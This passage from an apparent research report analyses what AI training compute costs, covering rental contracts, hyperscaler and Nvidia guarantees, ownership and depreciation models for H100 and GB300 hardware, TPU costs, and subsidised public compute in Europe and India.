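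A lab without a strong credit rating can buy compute through a hyperscaler. In a common arrangement, the hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to the lab. The neocloud can then borrow on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue for bearing the risk. Nishball and colleagues warn that even hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of contracts, and that lenders are reluctant to finance contracts without such a guarantee.

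Nvidia has begun to guarantee neoclouds a minimum rent, usually for six years, so that they can get loans without first finding a five-year customer. In return, it takes a share of whatever they earn above the minimum. In one example, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 per GPU-hour in the first year and the neocloud rents out its GB300s for $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The customer pays $6.75 with or without the guarantee, but the guarantee gives customers a wider choice of shorter contracts. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, offers neoclouds a similar promise to rent back chips they cannot rent out.

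### What large contracts imply per GPU-hour

The largest contracts are usually announced as a total. Nebius (2025) valued a contract with Meta at about $3 billion over five years, and Visible Alpha (2026) describes a later one as worth up to $27 billion. A total becomes a price only when divided by the number of chips and hours:

implied price = contract value ÷ (chips × years × 8,760)

Three billion dollars over five years would rent about 22,800 chips at $3 an hour or 17,100 at $4, so we can't work out the hourly price from the total alone. The larger contract is even harder to price because it is for "up to" a stated amount, which Meta may never spend in full.

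Some disclosures can be converted to a price per GPU-hour because they include the number of chips or the amount of power. The clearest is Nvidia's guarantee to SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, for up to 40,000 GB300s. It is worth $4.88 billion over six years, which Nishball and colleagues convert to about $2.33 per GPU-hour. This is the minimum revenue SharonAI would receive, and the company hopes to rent the chips for much more.

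Nebius states the annual value of its new contracts per megawatt, which was over $25 million for those signed between July and September. To turn that into an hourly price, one must assume that:

- the chips are GB300s, and a megawatt runs 480 of them, as in SemiAnalysis' estimate of 24,000 for 50 megawatts
- the customer pays for all 8,760 hours in the year
- the whole contract value is for GPU servers, with nothing for extra storage or software

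The implied price is then $25 million ÷ (480 × 8,760), or $5.95. The number of chips per megawatt is the least certain of these assumptions. SharonAI plans 40,000 chips in 72 megawatts, or 556 per megawatt, while Firmus, another neocloud, has a Melbourne cluster with 18,000 in 42 megawatts, or 429. These two densities give the ranges in brackets below.

| Disclosure | Stated value | Implied price per GPU-hour |
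|---|---|---|
| Nebius, contracts signed July–September 2026 | over $25 million a year per megawatt | over $5.95 ($5.14–$6.66) |
| Nebius, contracts signed April–June 2026 | $20–25 million a year per megawatt | $4.76–$5.95 ($4.11–$6.66) |
| Firmus, expected revenue from a planned 360-megawatt cluster in Indonesia | $25–30 billion over six years | $2.75–$3.30 ($2.38–$3.70) |
| SharonAI, minimum revenue guaranteed by Nvidia | $4.88 billion over six years | $2.33 |
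| CoreWeave, all revenue July–September 2026 | $9.2 million a year per megawatt | $2.19 ($1.89–$2.45) |

The Nebius result for the latest quarter falls between the one-year and six-year prices in Nishball and colleagues' model, as expected for contracts that mostly last a few years. The Firmus figure is a forecast, and the estimate would be too low if the company installs a newer chip that needs more power.

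The CoreWeave figure comes from Jim Chanos, a short seller who has criticised the company, but CoreWeave's own accounts support it. Revenue of $3.66 billion in the quarter is $14.6 billion a year, or $9.15 million for each of the roughly 1,600 megawatts it had in operation on average. The implied price is rough because many of CoreWeave's chips are older models that use less power, so a megawatt runs more of them and the price per chip is lower. Some of the power also serves clusters that have only just started to earn money.

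New Nebius customers pay about 2.7 times as much per megawatt as CoreWeave's customers do on average. Both companies rent out Nvidia chips on multi-year terms, but most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from contracts signed before the 2026 price rises. When a customer signs, and for how long, can therefore affect what it pays nearly as much as how it gets its compute.

### When the supplier invests in the customer

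Some labs get money from the companies that sell them compute. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft gets some of its money back as cloud revenue, and Nvidia gets some back when Microsoft buys its chips.

The investment reduces the cash Anthropic needs at first, but it doesn't necessarily lower the price of the compute. If the investors pay what the shares are worth, Anthropic has sold up to $15 billion in shares to help pay a $30 billion bill, and each GPU-hour still costs the contract price. The investment acts as a discount only if the investors overpay. If they invested the full $15 billion at 20% more than the shares were worth, the extra $2.5 billion would take about 8% off the cost of the compute.

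The real price can also be higher than it looks, because a lab that needs the investment may accept a higher price for compute, and an outsider who sees only the two totals can't tell. The risk is greatest if the investor pays in cloud credits instead of cash. At the AWS list price of $6.88 per H100-hour in October 2026, $1 billion in credits bought 145 million hours. The same hours cost about $398 million at the $2.74 transaction price that EconoTimes reported that month. A lab that gave up $1 billion in shares for those credits would have paid 2.5 times the market price, though a large customer would normally negotiate a rate well below the list price.

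A supplier can also pay the customer in shares. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The shares are in effect a rebate on the chips that grows with AMD's share price, so OpenAI's compute costs less if investors expect its orders to make AMD successful.

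## What does it cost to own and run a cluster?

At January 2026 prices, an H100 owned by a medium-sized company costs about $1.91 per GPU-hour if it never stands idle. At August prices, a GB300 in a cluster of about 4,000 costs $3.84. Buying the hardware and paying interest on it account for more than half of each figure.

Rent covers everything the provider spends. An owner pays separately for the chips, the rest of the server, the network, a building or rented space, electricity, staff, repairs and the use of the money. The cost per useful GPU-hour is

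(annual capital charge + power + operations) ÷ (chips × 8,760 × utilisation)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and operations include space, staff and repairs. The capital charge works like the repayments on a loan. For hardware with price P, a service life of n years and an interest rate r,

annual capital charge = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A company that pays cash should count the interest too, because it gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

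### An eight-chip server

*The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, by the GPU cloud vendor CloudRift, gives an unusually complete list of costs. It prices an eight-chip H100 server at $240,000 and assumes the owner runs it for four years, then sells it for a fifth of that price. It also assumes the owner borrows the full $240,000 at 20% a year, a rate for a company without a strong credit record.

The server draws 10.2 kilowatts. Cooling and losses in the power supply add 30% to that, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3. Electricity costs 13.41 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner keeps the server in a colocation centre, a data centre that rents out space, cooling and power capacity, for $185 a month per kilowatt. Spare parts and support cost 4% of the purchase price each year. The remaining $850 a month pays for an internet connection, insurance and someone on site to handle the machine.

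These items add up to about $133,700 a year, or $1.91 for each of 70,080 GPU-hours. The server suits experiments and adjustments to existing models, but it can't replace a place in a training cluster because it has no fast network to other servers and the budget includes no engineers.

Newer servers cost more, and their prices vary widely. CloudRift puts a B200 server at $375,000, or $2.68 per GPU-hour. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running models on discarded GPUs, reports a British retailer's quote of $600,000 for a B200 system, which comes to $3.74 per GPU-hour by CloudRift's method. The two systems may differ in equipment, but server makers also raised their prices around that time. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) estimates the five-year cost of an eight-chip B300 server at $1.013 million including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.89 per GPU-hour. That is less than the $600,000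 B200 system's hourly cost, partly because the paper spreads the price over five years and does not mention interest.

### A cluster of 4,104 chips

The best recent evidence on rack prices comes from *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) by Data Gravity, an investor's newsletter that reviewed purchase orders. GB300 racks with 72 chips cost just under $5.0 million each in small orders, including about $3.4 million for the GPU modules. Press reports put the price at $6 million to $6.5 million.

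A cluster also needs storage and a network between racks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that these and other items raised a hyperscaler's cost for the previous rack, the GB200, from $3.1 million to $3.9 million. If they raise the cost of a GB300 rack by the same proportion, it comes to about $6.3 million, and 57 racks with 4,104 chips come to $359 million.

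The other assumptions for the cluster are:

- a service life of five years, interest of 10% and no resale value
- colocation at $196 a month per kilowatt, with each rack drawing 135 kilowatts
- electricity at 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial average in June 2026, and a PUE of 1.3
- repairs at 3% of the purchase price a year, the rate in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on the cost of running models
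- twenty staff at $330,000 each, which is the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assume for AI researchers and probably generous for operators

| Annual cost | H100 server, 8 chips | GB300 cluster, 4,104 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | $75,640 | $94.6 million |
| Electricity | $15,580 | $8.0 million |
| Rented space | $22,640 | $18.1 million |
| Repairs and spares | $9,600 | $10.8 million |
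| Staff (for the server, also connection and insurance) | $10,200 | $6.6 million |
| Total | $133,660 | $138.1 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour at full use | $1.91 | $3.84 |
| Cost per GPU-hour at 80% utilisation | $2.38 | $4.80 |

The GB300 costs twice as much per hour as the H100, but it has 2.3 times the dense peak speed. If the H100 server's owner could also borrow at 10%, the H100's cost would fall to $1.70 per hour, and the two chips would cost almost the same per unit of peak compute.

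Data Gravity's own estimate for the GB300 is lower, at $2.56 per GPU-hour with 90% utilisation. It assumes an installed rack costs $5.68 million and excludes the main network switches, storage and interest. Its only facility cost is a rent that may not include electricity. The table supports Data Gravity's conclusion that utilisation matters more than power prices. Free electricity would lower the cluster's cost per GPU-hour used by 6%, while a fall in utilisation from 100% to 80% would raise it by 25%.

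### When owning beats a one-year contract

Break-even utilisation is the ownership cost at full use divided by the contract price. A contract customer also pays for idle hours and loses time to failures, so those losses affect both sides about equally. But the customer can leave after a year, while the owner needs work for the machine for its whole life. Break-even utilisation is therefore best read as the share of the machine's life for which the owner has work.

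| One-year contract | Price per GPU-hour | Break-even, borrowing at 20% | Break-even, borrowing at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2025 | $1.70 | never | 100% |
| H100, January 2026 | $1.78 | never | 95% |
| H100, March 2026 | $2.35 | 81% | 72% |
| H100, May 2026 | $2.65 | 72% | 64% |
| GB300, July 2026 | $6.75 | 67% | 57% |

In October 2025, renting an H100 for a year cost a small company less than owning one. By May 2026, owning was cheaper for a company that had almost three years of work for a server with a four-year life. The March and May rows use January's hardware price, and a buyer in May may have paid more.

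Whether owning is cheaper than renting also depends on future rents. The GB300 break-even of 57% assumes that the one-year price stays at $6.75 for five years. If that price fell by 22% a year, it would average $4.37 over five years, and the owner would need to keep the machine busy for 88% of its life to break even. At that rate of decline, the average price of renewing every year for six years would match SemiAnalysis' six-year price of $4.00. Compared with the six-year contract, the break-even is 96%, so an owner who borrows at 10% saves almost nothing over a customer who could get that contract.

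A single training run rarely justifies buying a cluster or signing a long contract. A three-month run on 4,104 chips would use 5% of the cluster's five-year life.

*Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (Rogers, 2025) reports a much lower threshold of 33% for dedicated hardware against public cloud. That figure predates AWS's GPU price cuts of up to 44% in July 2025 (Uptime Institute, 2025). A full 44% cut would raise the threshold to 59%. AWS has since become expensive again compared with the owned server. The $1.91 server breaks even at 28% against AWS's October 2026 list price of $6.88 for an on-demand H100.

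### Universities and firms

*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025), a study of university computing, adds up the purchase price, maintenance, system administrators' salaries, power and space. It argues that moving to a commercial cloud may hide costs instead of reducing them. If a university cuts its support staff, researchers may take longer to do the same work because they lack the training, and computing budgets don't include that time. In the United States, universities usually buy cloud services for reasons other than saving money, such as demand that comes in bursts.

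This makes the comparison harder for a university than for a company. A university's computing centre may already have space and administrators, so a new server adds little to those costs. A department starting from nothing pays for both, and may need a full-time engineer for a few servers. An engineer at $150,000 a year would more than double the annual cost of one H100 server but add only about a tenth to the cost of ten.

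*Wattlytics* (2026), a planning tool from a university computing centre, also accounts for how fast the owner runs the chips. Above a certain clock speed, power use rises faster than speed, so slowing the chips reduces the electricity used per operation. The saving is limited where electricity is cheap. In the GB300 cluster, slowing the work by 10% would raise non-electricity costs per FLOP by about 11%, an increase larger than the whole electricity bill.

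Most studies for firms are about running models rather than training them. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculates when a company's own GPUs become cheaper than paying a model provider per token. The provider's price includes its profit on the model, so the break-even times are a poor guide to the price of training compute.

Lenovo, which sells servers, argues that owned machines are cheaper for long training runs. The calculations above support that for a buyer with years of steady work, but a seller has little reason to stress idle time or falling rental prices. TechRadar's opinion piece *The hidden mathematics of AI* compares a $250,000 H100 server with $825,000 for three years at a hyperscaler, but only the cloud price includes electricity, space and repairs. At CloudRift's rates, those and other running costs add about $174,000 to the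 owner's bill over three years. The cloud then costs 1.9 times as much as owning, rather than 3.3 times, even before counting the owner's interest.

### How Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a run

The calculations so far average the cost over a machine's life. To find the cost of a particular training run, Cottier and other researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated how much value the hardware lost during the run.

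They start with the earliest known price of the chip. If they have only the price of a bare GPU, they allow for the rest of the server by multiplying that price by 1.64, the average ratio for three older NVIDIA chips. They assume that the network between servers makes up 19% of the cluster's cost, so they divide the server's price by 0.81.

The value of the hardware then falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is the rate at which newer GPUs have offered more performance for the same money. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14, or 72%, of its value after one year. It keeps 38% after three years and 14% after six. The cost of a run is

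value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two terms multiply to 0.32, the yearly rate of loss when the run begins. The researchers calculate energy cost by multiplying the hardware's power rating by the share it actually draws (75% for GPUs), the PUE, the hours and the industrial electricity price.

Patel and Nishball estimated the price of an H100 server at about $190,000 in August 2025, or $23,750 per chip and $29,300 per chip with the network. Under Cottier and colleagues' method, a run on new chips at that price would cost $1.08 per chip-hour for the hardware and about $0.10 for energy. The same run two years later would cost $0.57 per chip-hour for the hardware, because the chips would have lost almost half their value. A run on older chips can therefore look cheaper even if it takes the same number of chip-hours.

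The method leaves out interest, buildings, operating staff and maintenance, which come to $58 million a year, or 42% of the total, for the GB300 cluster above. In the first year, the cluster's rapid loss of value offsets part of this omission. It would lose 28% of its price, about $99 million, slightly more than the $95 million capital charge with interest. For older hardware, the method's estimate is much lower than what an owner spends.

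Cottier and colleagues checked their estimates against two models with known costs. For BLOOM, a 2022 model by an international group of researchers, they estimated $0.8 million, while the project's budget and energy records suggest about $1.2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, they estimated $0.7 million, while the training log gives $1.98 million. Both estimates are below the known figures, though two cases are limited evidence of a pattern. They consider their amortised estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four. The depreciation rate contributes little to that uncertainty. Using a rate of 0.10 instead of 0.14 lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and using 0.18 raises them by 10%.

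In their cost breakdown, energy makes up 9% of the total. The chips make up 49% of the hardware cost, the rest of the server 32% and the network 19%, though the network's share is an assumption. In the GB300 cluster, the chips make up 54%, the rest of the server 25%, and the network and storage together 21%. Energy there is about 8% of first-year depreciation and energy combined, close to the 9% in the earlier breakdown.

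The proportions have therefore changed little, but a rack now costs much more. Data Gravity cites reports of $2.8 million to $3.4 million for the GB200 rack, and the GB300 rack, which has the same number of chips, sells for about $5 million. The assumption that hardware loses value every year has also proved unreliable in 2026.

### Three years or six?

In January 2020, Amazon began depreciating its servers over four years instead of three, according to theCUBE Research, and other large cloud companies followed. Meta moved to 5.5 years for most of its servers in January 2025. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) reports that this change alone cut Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income. According to Data Gravity, CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years and Amazon over four to five.

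The useful life an owner assumes in its accounts changes its reported profit but not the money it has spent. The cost of compute depends on how long the cluster actually lasts. The table shows the GB300 cluster's cost per GPU-hour at full use, assuming no resale value.

| Service life | Borrowing at 6% | Borrowing at 10% | Borrowing at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.94 | $5.22 | $5.94 |
| 4 years | $4.09 | $4.36 | $5.06 |
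| 5 years | $3.58 | $3.84 | $4.54 |
| 6 years | $3.24 | $3.50 | $4.21 |

At 10% interest, a life of three years makes the chips 49% dearer than a life of six.

According to The Dig, the investor Michael Burry argues that NVIDIA releases new chips so quickly that the old ones are worth running for only two or three years, and that cloud companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman, an investment manager, also estimates a useful life of about three years. He considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, its running costs and the cost of capital.

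Chips wear out fairly slowly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips after nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. One American supercomputing centre replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, though the H100 figure is based on about two failed cards in 146 days. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's Llama 3 run, but Meta counted interruptions rather than dead chips, and a restart can clear most GPU memory errors.

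An owner whose hardware is already paid for should keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, which are about $0.83 per GPU-hour for the H100 server. The H100 came out in September 2022, but EconoTimes reported that completed rentals in mid-October 2026 still brought in $2.74, more than three times the running costs. That rent also passed Brightman's stricter test, since it exceeded the full cost with a 20% loan, $1.91. Rents for the A100, which is two years older, had also risen since January.

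The same test gave a different result in October 2025, when the one-year contract price of $1.70 was below the full cost for an owner with a 20% loan and equal to it for one who borrowed at 10%. The 2026 rents are therefore strong evidence against a fixed life of three years, but weaker evidence for six. They reflect a shortage, and many new chips arriving at once could push the H100's rent back down. Zeoli also points out that a GPU earns most of its money early, so a buyer who plans on equal income in all six years will earn less than expected in the later ones, even if the chip still works.

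Four or five years is a reasonable lifespan to assume for a new cluster. At 10% interest, an owner who uses the chips for six years instead of five gains about 34 cents per GPU-hour.

### Why large owners pay less

CloudRift estimates that the largest companies' ownership costs are 30% to 50% below its own figures, which would be $0.95 to $1.34 per hour for an H100. Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis use a figure just above that range, $1.42 per GPU-hour before any provider's profit. They base it on a hyperscaler's total cost of $250,000 per server, including network and storage. SemiAnalysis had earlier calculated $1.525 for a relatively poor operator that borrows at 13%.

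Volume discounts explain some of the difference. A hyperscaler paid about $190,000 for a server in August 2025. Five months later the price in CloudRift's data was $240,000, although the equipment may not have been identical. A very large customer can also bargain by threatening to switch suppliers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in *TPUv7* that OpenAI saved about 30% on its NVIDIA chips this way before it had installed any Google chips. They argue that NVIDIA prefers investing in such customers to lowering its prices.

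A low interest rate matters about as much. CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on a loan secured by Meta's contract, while CloudRift assumes a smaller company would pay 20%. Over five years, borrowing at 6% instead of 20% cuts the cost of the GB300 cluster by 21%.

The largest owners also build their own data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the cost of capacity at about $15 billion a gigawatt in an interview that Feeley quotes. Feeley takes this to include servers as well as buildings, but it more likely covers buildings and power equipment, since the racks alone for a gigawatt would cost about $28 billion at $5 million each. Financed at 6% over 15 years, a common length for data-centre leases, $15 billion a gigawatt comes to $1.54 million a year per megawatt, compared with $2.35 million for colocation at $196 a month per kilowatt. Owning the building would then save about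 a third of the rent, or a little over 4% of the total cost in the GB300 example, before the owner's maintenance costs. Large operators also waste less power, with a PUE of about 1.1.

### Chips of the owner's own design

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimates that Ironwood, the seventh generation, costs Google $1.03 per chip-hour to own and run. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% below that of NVIDIA's GB200, and Patel and colleagues estimate that its full cost to Google is about 44% lower.

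Google saves money with TPUs mostly because it pays less in supplier margins. It still pays a high margin on the chip to Broadcom, which helps design it. NVIDIA, however, charges roughly four times its production cost, and it earns its margin on the processors, network cards, switches and cables in the system as well as on the GPUs.

Outside customers pay Google's margin too. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* compares chips' performance per dollar at the designer's cost and at the customer's. On one test, Ironwood produces 50.4% more tokens per dollar than a B200 at the customer's cost and 76.7% more at Google's. These figures imply a cost of about $1.21 per chip-hour for a lab that buys TPUs. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated a cost of $1.60 for Anthropic, which rents them.

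| Who uses the Ironwood TPU | Estimated cost per chip-hour | Compared with Google's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.03 | – |
| A large laboratory that buys TPUs | $1.21 | 17% more |
| Anthropic, renting from Google's cloud | $1.60 | 55% more |

The estimates come from different dates and from one firm's cost model, which that firm sells. Other figures in the same article are consistent with them. Patel and colleagues value Anthropic's rental of 600,000 TPUs at $42 billion, which is almost exactly what five years would cost at $1.60 per TPU-hour. Anthropic also ordered 400,000 TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, compared with about $69,000 per chip for a GB300 rack.

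These estimates are much higher than the one used in earlier studies of training costs. Google had never sold TPUs when Cottier and colleagues wrote, so they averaged a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on the price of similar GPUs. The result was about $5,000 per chip for each of the first four generations. They warn that estimates for models trained on TPUs could be wrong by a factor of five.

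How much a TPU saves on training depends on how much of its peak speed it reaches. According to Patel and colleagues, if a GB300 reaches 30% of its peak speed, Google pays the same per FLOP on a TPU that reaches only 15%, and Anthropic on one that reaches 19%. If both chips reached 30%, Google would pay half as much per FLOP on the TPU and Anthropic 37% less. Patel and colleagues also give larger savings of 62% for Google and 52% for Anthropic, but these assume that TPUs reach 40%, and they cite no published training run to support that.

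Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers who can write software for TPUs, and most other labs do not. A buyer without such engineers would probably get a lower share of the chips' peak speed. In September 2026, the software that lets TPUs run ordinary PyTorch programs, which most AI developers write, was still in private testing.

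## What do users of government-subsidised compute pay, and how much can they get?

Many users of subsidised compute pay nothing for it. Start-ups in the European Union and academics in South Korea get approved GPU-hours free, and South Korean companies pay at most 10% of the market price. In India, the government pays part of a rate agreed with private clouds, which probably leaves a start-up paying about ₹92 ($1.02) an hour for an H100. But access is limited. A single South Korean project can get at most 256 chips, and two of Europe's supercomputers have stopped taking new requests.

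Governments subsidise compute in three main ways. Some own supercomputers and give approved users free time on them. Some agree a discounted price with private clouds and pay part of the bill. Others issue vouchers, which repay users a share of what they spend renting from a commercial cloud.

The one-year rental price of an H100 rose from about $1.78 per GPU-hour in January 2026 to $2.65 in May. A voucher that repays half the bill would have left the user paying $0.89 in January and $1.33 in May. A user with free time on a public machine would have paid nothing in either month, though more people may have competed for the machine.

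### Free time on Europe's supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. It has chosen 19 sites, called AI Factories, to offer AI developers computing time and technical help. EuroHPC JU says that time awarded through its calls is free. Among companies, only small and medium-sized ones, including start-ups, get free time for their own projects. Other industrial users can buy time on commercial terms, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, published by the operators of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland.

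Companies apply at one of three levels, depending on how much they need.

| Level | GPU-hours per project | Length | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | small amounts, for testing | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | up to 50,000 | up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | more than 50,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the lowest level as non-competitive and first come, first served. The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU-hours would run 128 chips for 16 days. That would cost about $137,000 at the $2.74 per GPU-hour that EconoTimes reported for completed H100 rentals in October 2026. Large Scale has two cut-off dates a month, so an applicant who has just missed one waits about a month in all.

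Large Scale requests are also capped for each machine. Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a grant-search site's copy of the call, puts the cap for MareNostrum 5 at 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal. But the machine offers only 339,000 GPU-hours a month, the output of 464 chips running nonstop. The call's worked example gives a minimum of 12 months for a project of the maximum size, but at that rate it would take 13.7 months, longer than the longest allocation. The real limit is therefore about 4.07 million GPU-hours, worth about $11 million at the same H100 price.

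The monthly figure seems to cover all projects in the call. If so, one project at the ceiling would use all of it. A notice in the call lists MareNostrum 5 and LUMI-G, the GPU part of the Finnish machine, as unavailable for new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand". Applicants who had planned to use either must choose another machine, possibly with different chips. EuroHPC's GPUs include NVIDIA's A100, H100 and H200 and AMD's MI250X, so moving can mean rewriting software and accepting a different throughput share.

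Scientists and partners in EU-funded projects use a separate route for AI, with an application deadline every two months and access within a month of the deadline. The older routes for scientific computing are slower. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives a review time of four months for ordinary large projects and six months for the very largest. Both types of project have only two deadlines a year, so a scientist with a very large project could wait almost a year.

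Some countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye, are also eligible to use machines that EuroHPC acquired before 2020. Some national agencies allocate their own computing time. BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*, from the Barcelona centre that runs MareNostrum 5, describes a Turkish route for start-ups and a Portuguese one for small firms. Spain's national network allocates time three times a year, for about four months at a time.

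In return, users agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the programme and write a final report. They get no money for staff or data, so using free GPU-hours still costs them something. The developers of the Mecellem models reached only about 20% of peak speed on MareNostrum 5, which meant longer waits and more work for their engineers.

Taxpayers cover the rest, about half through the EU and half through national governments. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* listed €1.23 billion for buying machines, of which the EU contributed €578 million, or 47%. EuroHPC JU also pays half of the running costs of the largest systems and 35% for smaller systems and upgrades. Since December 2021 it has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one server, and many have no GPUs, so the total is a poor measure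 of how much AI training the programme has supported.

The United States and the United Kingdom also offer free computing time, mostly for research. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by the US National Science Foundation since January 2024, gives researchers and educators access to federal supercomputers and to services that companies contribute. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. In both countries, users apply for a fixed allocation instead of renting by the hour.

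### Europe's competitions for larger allocations

Europe awards some of its largest allocations as prizes. In an earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on two supercomputers over 12 months, according to LUMI. An equal share would be 2 million GPU-hours each, or 228 GPUs running for a year. The competition drew 94 proposals, so about one in 24 won.

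In February, EuroHPC JU (2026) launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offered a larger prize to a single winner. It asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters or the equivalent. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. In June, the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named the winner, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

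EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs installed in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. If capacity were proportional to the number of chips, the winner's 2.5% share would equal about 760 chips at that time and 1,440 after the new machines open. The new chips are faster, so the share could amount to fewer than 1,440 of them. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model of about the size the challenge requires, on up to 16,000 H100s, though for much less than a year.

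### The AI gigafactories

The EU's plan for much larger sites has not yet produced any compute. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU described an AI gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced chips that would cost €4 billion to €5 billion (€5 billion is roughly $6 billion). That budget now looks low, because 100,000 chips at the GB300 rack price of $69,000 per chip would cost $6.9 billion, excluding storage and the network between racks.

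The Commission opened the call for bids on 30 July. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission wants up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. EuroHPC JU and 18 member states will use the public money to buy computing time from the operators. The public buyers could then give users that time free, as EuroHPC does now, or sell it at a discount.

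The EU's call for AI gigafactories has two lots. Their required sizes are multiples of the number of chips in Europe's most powerful AI Factory, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU expects the largest AI Factories to have about 25,000 chips.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
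| EU money per project, phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Chips in phase one, relative to the largest AI Factory | at least equal | about twice |
| Chips in phase two | three times phase one | at least four times the largest AI Factory |

If the largest factory has 25,000 chips, only a large site in its second phase would reach the 100,000 in the original plan.

The EU has committed money only for the first phase. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports a commitment of €1 billion, which is what the first phase would cost the EU if it backed all seven projects in full. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, which politicians have yet to agree.

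Bidders have other doubts, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by the news site Reporter. People in the industry say that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they put demand at about 30% training and 70% running. The Commission says public funds will cover 34% of a project's costs, but the money can pay only for the AI chips. If the 34% applied to the chips alone, and the chips made up 54% of the hardware cost as in the GB300 cluster in the previous section, the public share would be about 18% of the hardware cost and less of the whole project's. These complaints are anonymous and come from companies that would gain from a larger subsidy, though the budget gap is a matter of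 record.

The deadlines support the claim that bidders are hesitant. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals. The formal call was due to close on 12 November 2026, but the Commission moved the date to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026) also gives 3 December for the large sites, and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December for the large sites, so their exact deadline is uncertain. The absence of bids weeks before a deadline is weak evidence by itself, because consortia tend to bid late. TelecomTV names several that are preparing offers, including groups around Telefónica, Orange and Telia, while Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics.

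The Commission expects to choose winners in the first half of 2027, and each site has up to 18 months from contract signing to start operating. A site whose contract is signed in mid-2027 might therefore not provide any GPU-hours until the end of 2028.

### India's price of ₹65 an hour

India's government relies mainly on privately owned chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme approved in March 2024, it invites cloud companies to bid to supply GPU-hours, lists their chips on an online portal and pays part of each approved user's bill. Compute gets ₹4,563 crore of the mission's ₹10,372 crore budget, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). A crore is ten million, so the compute budget is about $507 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions here.

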